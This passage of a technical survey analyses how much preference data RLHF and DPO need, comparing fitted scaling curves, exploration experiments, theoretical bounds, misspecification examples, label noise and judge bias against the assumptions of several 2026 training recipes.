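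The model's big weakness is that it assumes rewards are independent, so a label on one response gives no information about any other. With a linear reward on 100 features, by contrast, enough comparisons determine all 100 weights, and therefore the rewards of responses that nobody has compared, so the amount of data eventually stops limiting performance. Real reward models are somewhere in between. Taken literally, the theorem predicts no gain in the experiments that follow, because every evaluation prompt and its responses are new. It applies only if a "response" stands for a general kind of answer that recurs across prompts, and p measures how often it recurs.

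### How well the law fits

The experiments use a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, all trained on responses from one fixed policy. The evaluation covers 128 new prompts with 8,192 sampled responses each. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues take the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reaches for any N up to 8,192. They also test exponential tilting, which reweights the same samples by the formula for the KL-regularised optimum and, like best-of-N, does not train a policy.

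They then fit a straight line to this peak reward as a function of each of √(log M), log M, √M and M. The next table gives R², the share of the variation that each line explains.

| Proxy, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, perfect labels, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, Bradley–Terry labels, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
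| 1.7B, Bradley–Terry labels, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, perfect labels, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth like √M or M, but they provide much weaker evidence for choosing between √(log M) and log M. For the 0.6B proxies, the difference between these two fits is not statistically significant, and log M fits slightly better when labels are noisy. For the larger proxies with perfect labels, the tests favour √(log M).

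The log M and √(log M) curves are hard to tell apart because, if both start and end at the same points, at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. They diverge at larger M, where a developer would need 150 million comparisons in total to repeat that rise under log M and about 1.2 billion under √(log M).

How the dataset grew matters more for a developer. The team enlarged it by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. A typical preference dataset has one or a few pairs per prompt, so 300,000 comparisons would cover perhaps 100,000 prompts or more. Since Hou and colleagues found new questions more valuable than extra solutions, a curve for ordinary datasets could start much higher and have a different slope.

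In practice, developers also fall slightly short of the measured peak, because finding the best N requires gold rewards. Stopping too early or too late results in lower performance.

### Matching 200,000 labels with 20,000

In these experiments the responses always come from the same policy. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a study from Google DeepMind, measured what happens when the learner chooses what to label. They started from a supervised fine-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and used 200,000 training prompts. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the labels, drawn at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities. They compared four algorithms:

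- Offline RLHF collects all its labels on responses from the initial policy, fits a reward model and then trains the policy.
- Periodic RLHF collects 25,600 labels at a time on responses from the latest policy, and after each batch retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the labels so far.
- Online RLHF makes small updates to both models after every 64 labels.
- Information-directed exploration adds a model of uncertainty to online RLHF and uses it to choose which responses to compare.

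With fewer than 20,000 labels, the exploring algorithm matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. This reduction is much larger than the roughly 12% estimated for SE-POPO's bonus, but SE-POPO was compared with a method that already collected fresh responses in every round, whereas offline RLHF collects none.

Earlier versions of online RLHF improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant, called the affirmative nudge, to the update for each response prevented this collapse. Without the nudge, the update moves a response's log-probability in proportion to its predicted chance of beating the other response in the pair, minus ½. If the better response has a 73% chance of winning, its weight is +0.23 and the other's is −0.23. With a nudge of 0.05, the weights become +0.28 and −0.18.

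The nudge may help by stopping probability from leaking to unlikely tokens, which the labels don't cover. That would be the same kind of leak that Song and colleagues found in DPO. If responses came from the exact current policy, a constant added to every push would cancel out on average, because probabilities must sum to one. But the algorithm draws each token only from the five most likely, so on average the constant raises the total probability of those five.

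The uncertainty model is an ensemble of 100 small networks, or heads, on top of the reward model's main network. Each head sums the outputs of a fixed random network and a network trained on the labels. All the heads are trained on the same labels, so their predictions converge where the labels are informative, but still differ elsewhere because each head has a different random network. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

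For each prompt, the algorithm samples 16 responses, which form 120 pairs, and sends the labeller the pair on which the heads disagree most about which response would win. For a question about the sentiment of a text, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral". The method closely resembles the enhancer of Xiong and colleagues, but uses disagreement among heads in place of a confidence set. Measuring disagreement in win probabilities also helps the algorithm avoid lopsided pairs, whose labels contain little information. The method doesn't help with very rare responses, though, because all 16 candidates come from the current policy.

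It is hard to know how much of the tenfold saving comes from better data, because the online algorithms also train the policy differently. They use the nudge and train on the best and worst of 16 samples, while offline RLHF trains on random pairs. The online algorithms also generate about 32 responses per label. Some of these changes might improve offline RLHF too, without new comparisons.

### The thousandfold projection

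To project the gain, Asghari and colleagues fit the win rate over the initial policy after n labels with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each algorithm. The part of the win rate still missing from 100% shrinks as a power of n. Extending both curves, they project that a million labels with exploration would match a billion labels offline, a gain of 1,000.

This projection extrapolates the offline curve by a factor of 5,000, because the study had 200,000 training prompts with one label each. The two stated matches (20,000 labels against 200,000, and a million against a billion) imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF. If the first match stayed the same, the projected gain would fall from 1,000 to about 460 if offline RLHF's b were 10% higher, and rise to about 2,600 if it were 10% lower.

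A more basic problem is that the formula lets both algorithms approach a win rate of 100%. Some prompts have short correct answers that the initial model may already give. No response can reliably beat those answers, so the simulated labeller would choose each response about half the time. If 10% of prompts were like this, the highest possible win rate would be 95%, and both curves would flatten near it. The point at which a billion offline labels match a million of the other algorithm's labels would then depend on unmeasured details of the curves.

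The theory allows either outcome. Under Kim and colleagues' bounds for repeated DPO, the saving in comparisons levels off at a fixed factor. In Huang and colleagues' example, DPO on a fixed dataset improves only logarithmically, so a better method's saving would grow without limit. The tenfold gain is a solid result for this simulated labeller, but the thousandfold gain is a guess that assumes two fitted curves keep their shape.

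### Measured curves and proved rates

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate w corresponds to a reward gap of log(w/(1 − w)). For the curve fitted in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, this gap is approximately log 2 + b·log(n/a) when w is close to 1. Ignoring differences between prompts, the reward gain therefore grows like log n, which is one of the two forms that fit the data of Aouad and colleagues well.

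The theorems in earlier sections describe a different shape. They bound the distance to the best policy in some class, and that distance shrinks to zero as the number of comparisons, n, grows. The gain over the starting model therefore approaches a ceiling, as in "ceiling − c/√n" for a 1/ε² sample complexity or "ceiling − c/n" for 1/ε. One way to compare the shapes is to measure how much of the rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons has happened by 13,400, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

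| Shape of the curve | Share of the rise by 13,400 comparisons |
|---|---|
| M | 4% |
| √M | 17% |
| log M | 50% |
| √(log M) | 54% |
| ceiling − c/√M | 83% |
| ceiling − c/M | 96% |

Aouad and colleagues tested the first four. The two forms with a ceiling would probably fit less well than the logarithmic ones. If the ten measured points for the 0.6B proxies lay exactly on the √(log M) curve, the best fit of "ceiling − c/√M" would have an R² of about 0.89, higher than for √M but clearly lower than for log M.

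This doesn't contradict the theorems. Upper bounds with large constants allow almost any curve at these sizes. Realisability also fails, since a proxy with 0.6 billion parameters can't reproduce a gold model with 70 billion. Most importantly, the theorems for J keep β fixed, so there is a single optimal policy to approach. Aouad and colleagues instead choose the best KL divergence separately for each dataset, so the target policy changes with the dataset. Since a larger dataset supports a larger divergence, each extra comparison both improves the estimate and allows optimisation to a larger KL divergence.

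We also can't calculate how far a policy falls short of the best one from its gain over the starting model unless we know the maximum possible gain. Suppose a policy gains 2.0 in reward after n = 10,000 comparisons and 2.2 after 100,000. If the shortfall shrinks like 1/√n, the maximum gain is 2.29 and the gain after a million comparisons will be 2.26. If it shrinks like 1/n, both will be 2.22. If the gain grows linearly with log n, it has no maximum and will reach 2.4 after a million. The first two measurements fit all three patterns equally well, and a third would have to be very precise to distinguish 2.22 from 2.26.

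Testing a 1/ε or 1/ε² rate directly would require an experiment with a known optimum. The researcher would fix β and pick a gold reward that the proxy can represent exactly, such as a linear function of the proxy's own frozen features. For each evaluation prompt, the researcher would then compute the KL-regularised optimum π\* on a large pool of sampled responses with gold scores. The loss in J is β·KL(π̂ ‖ π\*). Aouad and colleagues already have such pools and compute tilted policies on them, so most of the setup exists. Labels should follow Bradley–Terry probabilities, as the theorems assume.

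On a plot with logarithmic axes, the loss should fall along a line with slope −½ for a 1/ε² rate and −1 for a 1/ε rate. These are easy to tell apart, because over a 500-fold increase in data the loss would fall by a factor of about 22 at the first rate and 500 at the second. Repeating the sweep at several values of β would be a stricter test of the theory, because the faster rate should appear only once the loss is below about β. To test the regret bounds, the researcher would plot cumulative regret against both √T and log T.

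## Whether training pipelines in use meet the assumptions

The researcher in the experiment just described would control the reward, the labels and β. Developers control much less, and their pipelines have changed a lot since InstructGPT. Two open recipes from 2026 are detailed enough to compare with the theorems.

### Two recipes from 2026

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 106-billion-parameter model that a team at Amazon trained in eight stages. The first is SFT on 9 million examples. The next six use reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of agent task. RLHF comes last because a learned reward is easy to exploit, and the team wanted to train the policy against it as briefly as possible. In that stage, Skywork, an open 8-billion-parameter reward model, scores new responses to prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference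 dataset. The team hired no labellers and did not use the dataset's own preference labels.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. RLHF is the fifth of its eight training stages. At each RLHF step, the model generates 16 responses to each of 128 prompts, and an AI judge with 235 billion parameters compares all 120 pairs of responses to each prompt. That makes 15,360 comparisons per step and about 460,000 over roughly 30 steps.

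| | InstructGPT | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages before RLHF | SFT | SFT, instruction following, a mix of domains, distillation | SFT and six reinforcement learning stages |
| Stages after RLHF | None | Long context, coding, software engineering | None |
| Source of labels | People | AI judge | Open reward model |
| New feedback | Scores from a fixed reward model | 15,360 comparisons per step | 3,840 scores per iteration |
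| KL weight | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.03 | None given for RLHF |

Olmo 3, from 2025, still ran DPO on a fixed dataset.

In both 2026 recipes, several stages come between SFT and RLHF, so the reference policy for RLHF is not simply the SFT model. In Nemotron-Cascade 2, the long-context stage that follows RLHF has no KL penalty. The finished model is therefore not meant to be π\*, the optimum of the preference stage, which the theorems measure distance from.

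It is also unclear what counts as a comparison. The judge and the reward model both existed before the models they helped to train, so their training data cannot include those models' responses. If the goal is to satisfy the judge, Nemotron-Cascade 2 collects plenty of fresh data and the online theorems apply. But the human labels behind the judge are a fixed dataset gathered on other models, so the offline coverage conditions apply if the goal is to satisfy people.

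Nemotron-Cascade 2 also has a distillation stage that passes on preferences without new comparisons. The model writes responses, and a stronger teacher supplies a target probability for each token. One of the teachers had already gone through RLHF. On the creative writing part of Arena Hard, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 40.6 to 71.0, while RLHF from the same starting point took 160 steps to reach 71.2. The comparisons used to train the teacher still count toward the total, but none of the theorems covers learning preferences through distillation.

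### The bounds at usual KL weights

Kim and colleagues give the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the factor e^(2/β) in the greedy bound is about 5 × 10⁸ at β = 0.1 and 7 × 10⁸⁶ at β = 0.01.

The next table shows how many rounds pass before the greedy bound drops below the trivial limit of 2 per round, with a million candidate rewards and all constants set to 1.

| KL weight β | e^(2/β) | Rounds before the bound says anything |
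|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 450 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 12,000 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹² |
| 0.03 | 9 × 10²⁸ | 10³⁴ |
| 0.01 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 2 × 10⁹³ |

The Llama 2 team had about 2.9 million comparisons, so at β = 0.1 the bound is about a million times too weak for a dataset of that size. Setting the constants to 1 also makes the bound look tighter than it is. With the constant of 72 from the proof for numerical rewards and 95% confidence, the bound is vacuous below about 190,000 rounds even at β = 1.

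Real rewards also seldom fit between 0 and 1. On average, Skywork scored the preferred response 4.2 higher than the rejected one in HH-RLHF and 6.7 higher in HelpSteer3, another preference dataset. If rewards range over 5 units and β is 0.1, dividing both by 5 gives the same optimal policy with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.02. The factor is then about 10⁴³. The bounds for XPO and χPO instead multiply the number of comparisons by e^(4R), which is about 20 million when R = 4.2.

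Regret bounds for optimistic algorithms avoid the exponential factor in β, but they still depend on the complexity of the reward class. For a reward with 4,096 weights, one for each feature in the last layer of Llama 7B, and 100 possible values per weight, the √T bound with constants of 1 drops below 2 per round only after about 220 million comparisons. So even the better bound gives no guarantee for a preference dataset of ordinary size.

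The KL weight in a training recipe can differ from the β in the theorems. Nemotron-Cascade 2 normalises rewards by subtracting the mean over the 16 responses to each prompt and dividing by the standard deviation, s. A KL coefficient of 0.03 on these normalised rewards acts like β = 0.03·s on the original ones. If s is 2 for one prompt and 0.2 for another, the effective β is 0.06 and 0.006 respectively. The KL penalty is therefore weakest for prompts whose responses get the most similar rewards, and no single value of β describes the whole run.

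### What an empty bound still explains

The factor e^(2/β) enters the proof at a single step, to cover the case where two policies' reward estimates differ by 1, the most that rewards between 0 and 1 allow. If the estimates differ by at most a on every response, the factor is only e^(2a/β). At β = 0.1 and a = 0.1, that is 7.4 instead of 485 million. The final number is useless to a developer, but the proof is still useful because it shows that the quantity that matters is the error in the reward relative to β. Once the error is about as small as β, each policy's samples are informative about the others.

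The size of the bound also depends on how tight the proof is. For general preferences, where no reward has to explain the labels, the first bound for greedy sampling contained a factor of e^(9/β)/β³, or about 10⁴² at β = 0.1. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* analyses the same algorithm with a tighter argument and reduces this factor to e^(1/β)/β, or about 220,000. Both bounds multiply their factor by the same eluder dimension and logarithm.

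A quantity can appear in an upper bound without mattering, as the eluder dimension did in the first greedy bound for Bradley–Terry labels, so a lower bound or an experiment has to confirm that a factor is real. The delay that Xie and colleagues proved for online DPO confirms some exponential growth in 1/β, but at β = 0.03 it lasts only 32 rounds, while the greedy upper bound is uninformative until 10³⁴ rounds. It is safe to conclude that a weaker pull toward the reference policy (a smaller β) makes learning without exploration harder in the worst case, but the theory does not identify the β at which a developer should start to worry.

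### When DPO and the two-stage method disagree

Realisability is a different kind of assumption, because more data cannot make up for its failure. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with the two-stage method when both have unlimited labels and perfect optimisation. Their results depend on which class is too restricted:

- If the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains π\*, both methods find π\*.
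- If only the policy class is too small, the two-stage method still finds the best available policy, and DPO can do worse.
- If only the reward class is too small, DPO finds π\*, and the two-stage method can do worse.
- If both are too small, either method can win. When the two classes correspond exactly, the methods tie, and DPO on fresh samples can beat both.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives a small example of how DPO goes wrong in the second case. The example has three responses, fair, good and bad, with rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy being trained has one parameter, θ, and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make the good response more likely only by making the fair one less likely.

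The rewards that DPO can express are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a constant. DPO fits θ so that the predicted win rates match the true ones as closely as possible, weighting each pair by how often labellers compared it. If they compared only the fair response with the bad one, the best fit is βθ = 1, the true reward gap between those two. At β = 1, the policy then gives the good response 9% of the time, and the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.85, even though every label was drawn from the Bradley–Terry model.

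The next table gives the results at β = 1 with unlimited labels.

| Method | θ | Expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons fair against bad, the rest split equally | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| DPO repeated on fresh samples until it settles | −0.87 | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| Reward model, then the best θ | −1.00 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

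A reward model with a free number for each response recovers the true gaps in all these cases, whatever the mix of pairs. With equal frequencies, DPO moves in the right direction but stops less than halfway. Fresh samples help because the policy stops producing the pairs that distort its training. Repeated DPO ends within 0.002 of the best J but does not reach it, which agrees with the theorem of Shi and colleagues that online sampling cannot always close the gap.

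The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds variables to the DPO loss. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) are the sum of −½·(1, −1, 0) and 1½·(1, 1, 0). The policy can express the first part. The second part doesn't affect which small change in θ is best, but it distorts the ordinary DPO fit. The added variables absorb the second part, so the first step is θ = −½, which is correct when β is large. In tests on language models, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did. This result is consistent with the diagnosis, though the added flexibility could also help for other reasons.

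It is hard to say how often real models are in this situation. A network with billions of parameters can fit almost any set of labels it trains on, but it cannot set the probability of every possible text independently. The relative sizes of the reward model and the policy give a rough hint about which class is weaker. InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a policy of up to 175 billion, and Rufus-Air pairs 8 billion with 106 billion, so a poor reward is the more likely problem in both. Nemotron-Cascade 2 instead uses a judge almost eight times the size of the policy.

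Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim a more basic disagreement between the two methods. According to their theorem, the methods have the same objective only if π\* gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference policy strongly favours the worse response. For example, the earlier SFT model gives the good response once in 10,000 samples. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.2, π\* gives it only 1.5% of the time.

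The claim is too strong. Two-stage RLHF has the same target in this example. With an unrestricted policy and Bradley–Terry labels, the DPO loss is also lowest at 1.5%. The formula behind DPO describes how far the policy has moved from the reference and holds whichever response π\* prefers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also argue that gradients become small when the reference policy is bad. But each pair's weight starts at ½ for any reference policy, and in this example the weight for a win has fallen only to 0.27 at the optimum.

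The DPO loss can fall while the model continues to prefer the worse response, so a developer should also check the probabilities the model assigns to each response. One proposed method adds a constraint that the response labelled as preferred must have the higher probability. This changes the training target, and it would be a mistake for pairs where the worse response was labelled as preferred by chance.

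The two methods can also need different amounts of data when both classes are adequate. Shi and colleagues study a reward that depends on only k of d features. After n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model limited to k non-zero weights has an error of about k·log d/n. With d = 10,000 and k = 10, the reward model's error is about 109 times smaller, but finding its weights could mean searching some 10³³ sets of features. It is more practical to penalise the size of the weights. The error bound is then √(k·log d/n), which is lower than DPO's only up to about 1.1 million comparisons, ignoring constants.

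### What the labels measure

If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model but record the wrong answer 10% of the time, a response that should win with probability p wins with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). For a true reward gap of 1, the win rate falls from 73% to 68% and the fitted gap is 0.78. The noise shrinks the difference in win rate between two responses by a fifth, so telling them apart takes about 1.6 times as many comparisons when their rewards are almost equal.

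Mistakes like these also violate the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 2 and 4, and 10% of labels are flipped at random. Each neighbouring pair then appears to have a reward gap of about 1.42, so the gap between the first and last responses should be about 2.83. But the observed win rate for that pair is 89%, which corresponds to a gap of 2.05. No reward function fits all three pairs, even though the preferences followed the model before the labels were flipped.

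Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) add in *When Human Preferences Flip* that the chance of a mistake varies from pair to pair. Their method estimates this chance from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is and the reward gap between them. It gives less weight to pairs that labellers probably got wrong, and reverses a label if a mistake is more likely than not. But it learns the reward and the mistakes from the same labels, so it can separate them only by assuming a formula for mistakes. For example, a win rate of 68% could mean a reward gap of 1 with 10% mistakes or a gap of 0.78 with none.

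How much damage flipped labels appear to do depends on the metric. Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flipped labels can reduce the trained model's win rate by 30%. The reward models of Shen and colleagues lost little accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, but accuracy does not measure the size of the reward gaps that guide a policy.

Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish noisy labels from real differences in preference. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as subjective and different from one annotator to another. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 73% of the time, which would happen if every labeller chose the better response with probability 84%, or if 84% of labellers always chose one response and 16% always chose the other. More labels would show what everyone prefers in the first case but only what the majority prefers in the second,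 where a single reward function leaves the minority out. Asking the same labellers to compare the same responses again would distinguish the two cases.

The Skywork scores offer an indirect check on how well Bradley–Terry fits. If they are Bradley–Terry rewards, then at the average gap of 4.2 on HH-RLHF, the preferred response should win 98.5% of the time and two labellers should agree on 97% of pairs. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on 73%, though they were different people judging different prompts, and an average gap can hide many near-ties. Still, the difference is so large that the scores are probably on a much wider scale than human choices would justify. Chang and colleagues also warn that a higher score does not always mean a better response.

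A steady bias in an AI judge is worse than noise, because it does not average out. Kim and colleagues note that if the labels come from an imperfect judge, repeated DPO converges to the judge's preferences. Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 0.3, but the judge adds 0.5 to the reward of the long one. If the reference policy gives both equally often and β = 0.1, the trained policy gives the long answer 88% of the time, while π\* would give it 5% of the time. The expected reward is 0.25 lower than under π\*, and a million more comparisons would only make the estimate of the judge's preferences more precise. At β = 1 the same bias lowers the expected reward by 0.04. A small β therefore makes a biased judge more harmful and also makes the bounds larger.

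Both recipes include a hand-designed correction for length. Nemotron-Cascade 2 adds a bonus for answers that are both concise and good. Rufus-Air reduces the score of an overlong response, but only if the score is above zero. This threshold is odd under the Bradley–Terry model, because adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged but would change which responses are penalised.

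The Rufus-Air team also had to choose prompts to suit the reward model. HelpSteer3 has more varied prompts than HH-RLHF, but training on them raised the reward slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with complex constraints and agent tasks were unsuitable because the reward model, Skywork, could not score the responses reliably. A theorem that assumes one accurate reward for all prompts therefore applies, at best, to the prompts the team kept. On those prompts, RLHF raised the Arena Hard score from 83.1 to 89.1 for hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 for creative writing.

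### A few dozen gradient steps

Kim and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and the papers on greedy sampling assume that every update reaches the exact minimum of its loss. Nemotron-Cascade 2's training takes one gradient step per batch and about 30 in the whole RLHF stage. Rufus-Air's training takes two steps per batch, and the team released the model from iteration 29, after 58 steps, when training had used fewer than a third of the available prompts.

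In practice, the stopping point determines much of how far the policy moves from the reference policy, which theorists treat as controlled by β. By the earlier formula for exact updates with resets, stopping at round 29 instead of round 58 would double the final β. Gradient steps do not follow this formula exactly, but stopping them earlier also acts like a larger β. In the RLHF run that Yang, Liu and colleagues compared with distillation, going from 100 to 160 steps raised the creative writing score from 68.6 to 71.2 and lowered the score on hard prompts from 81.7 to 80.7. This is one run, and the drop on hard prompts is small, but there is no sign that the policy had settled at an optimum.

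The basic update in Nemotron-Cascade 2 is REINFORCE with normalised rewards. Huang, Jiang and colleagues proved that coverage can collapse under REINFORCE, so their result is more relevant to this recipe than Kim and colleagues' proof of fast convergence for exact updates.

The fast regret rates also fail when updates are inexact. If each policy misses its exact optimum by 0.01 in J, the regret grows by 0.01 every round, however accurate the reward estimate becomes, so a log T bound no longer holds. With only 30 rounds, the rate hardly matters, since log 30 is 3.4 and √30 is 5.5. The number of comparisons per batch and the quality of the starting policy matter more, and the batched theorems are the ones that include them.

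DPO on a fixed dataset has a similar problem. One pass over 100,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes 782 steps. At β = 0.1, the convergence bound of Nika and colleagues guarantees only that the squared error halves every 693,000 steps, and each of those steps uses the full dataset. Real training evidently makes useful progress much sooner, so the bound is very pessimistic, but no theorem establishes how close training should get to the minimum in 782 steps.

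### Pipelines and their closest theorems

The next table pairs each pipeline with the result that comes nearest to it. The rates leave out constants, dimensions and coverage factors.

| Pipeline | Closest theorem | Rate | Assumptions that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT: reward model, then PPO | Zhu and colleagues, pessimistic policy for a linear reward | 1/ε² comparisons | The policy is not pessimistic. The network's features change during training. PPO only approximates the optimum. |
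| Olmo 3: DPO on a fixed dataset | Song and colleagues, DPO under global coverage | 1/ε² comparisons | The data cannot cover every policy. The policy class may not contain π\*. Training stops short of the minimum. |
| Llama 2: new human labels every week | Xiong and colleagues, batched learning with an enhancer | 1/ε² comparisons | The reward is not linear in known features. Varied models and temperatures replace the enhancer. |
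| Repeated DPO with an AI judge | Kim and colleagues, on-policy DPO | 1/ε comparisons for a loss of ε in J, once batches are large enough | The judge has its own biases and may always pick the same winner. Features are not frozen. Updates are not exact. |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2: AI judge compares 16 responses | *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, general preferences | Regret of order (log T)², with a factor of e^(3/β) | No response comes from the reference policy. The effective β varies by prompt. Each batch gets one gradient step. |
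| Rufus-Air: fixed reward model scores fresh responses | Song and colleagues, two-stage method under local coverage | 1/ε² comparisons | The reward model learned from other models' responses. The length penalty changes the reward. The recipe gives no KL weight for this stage. |
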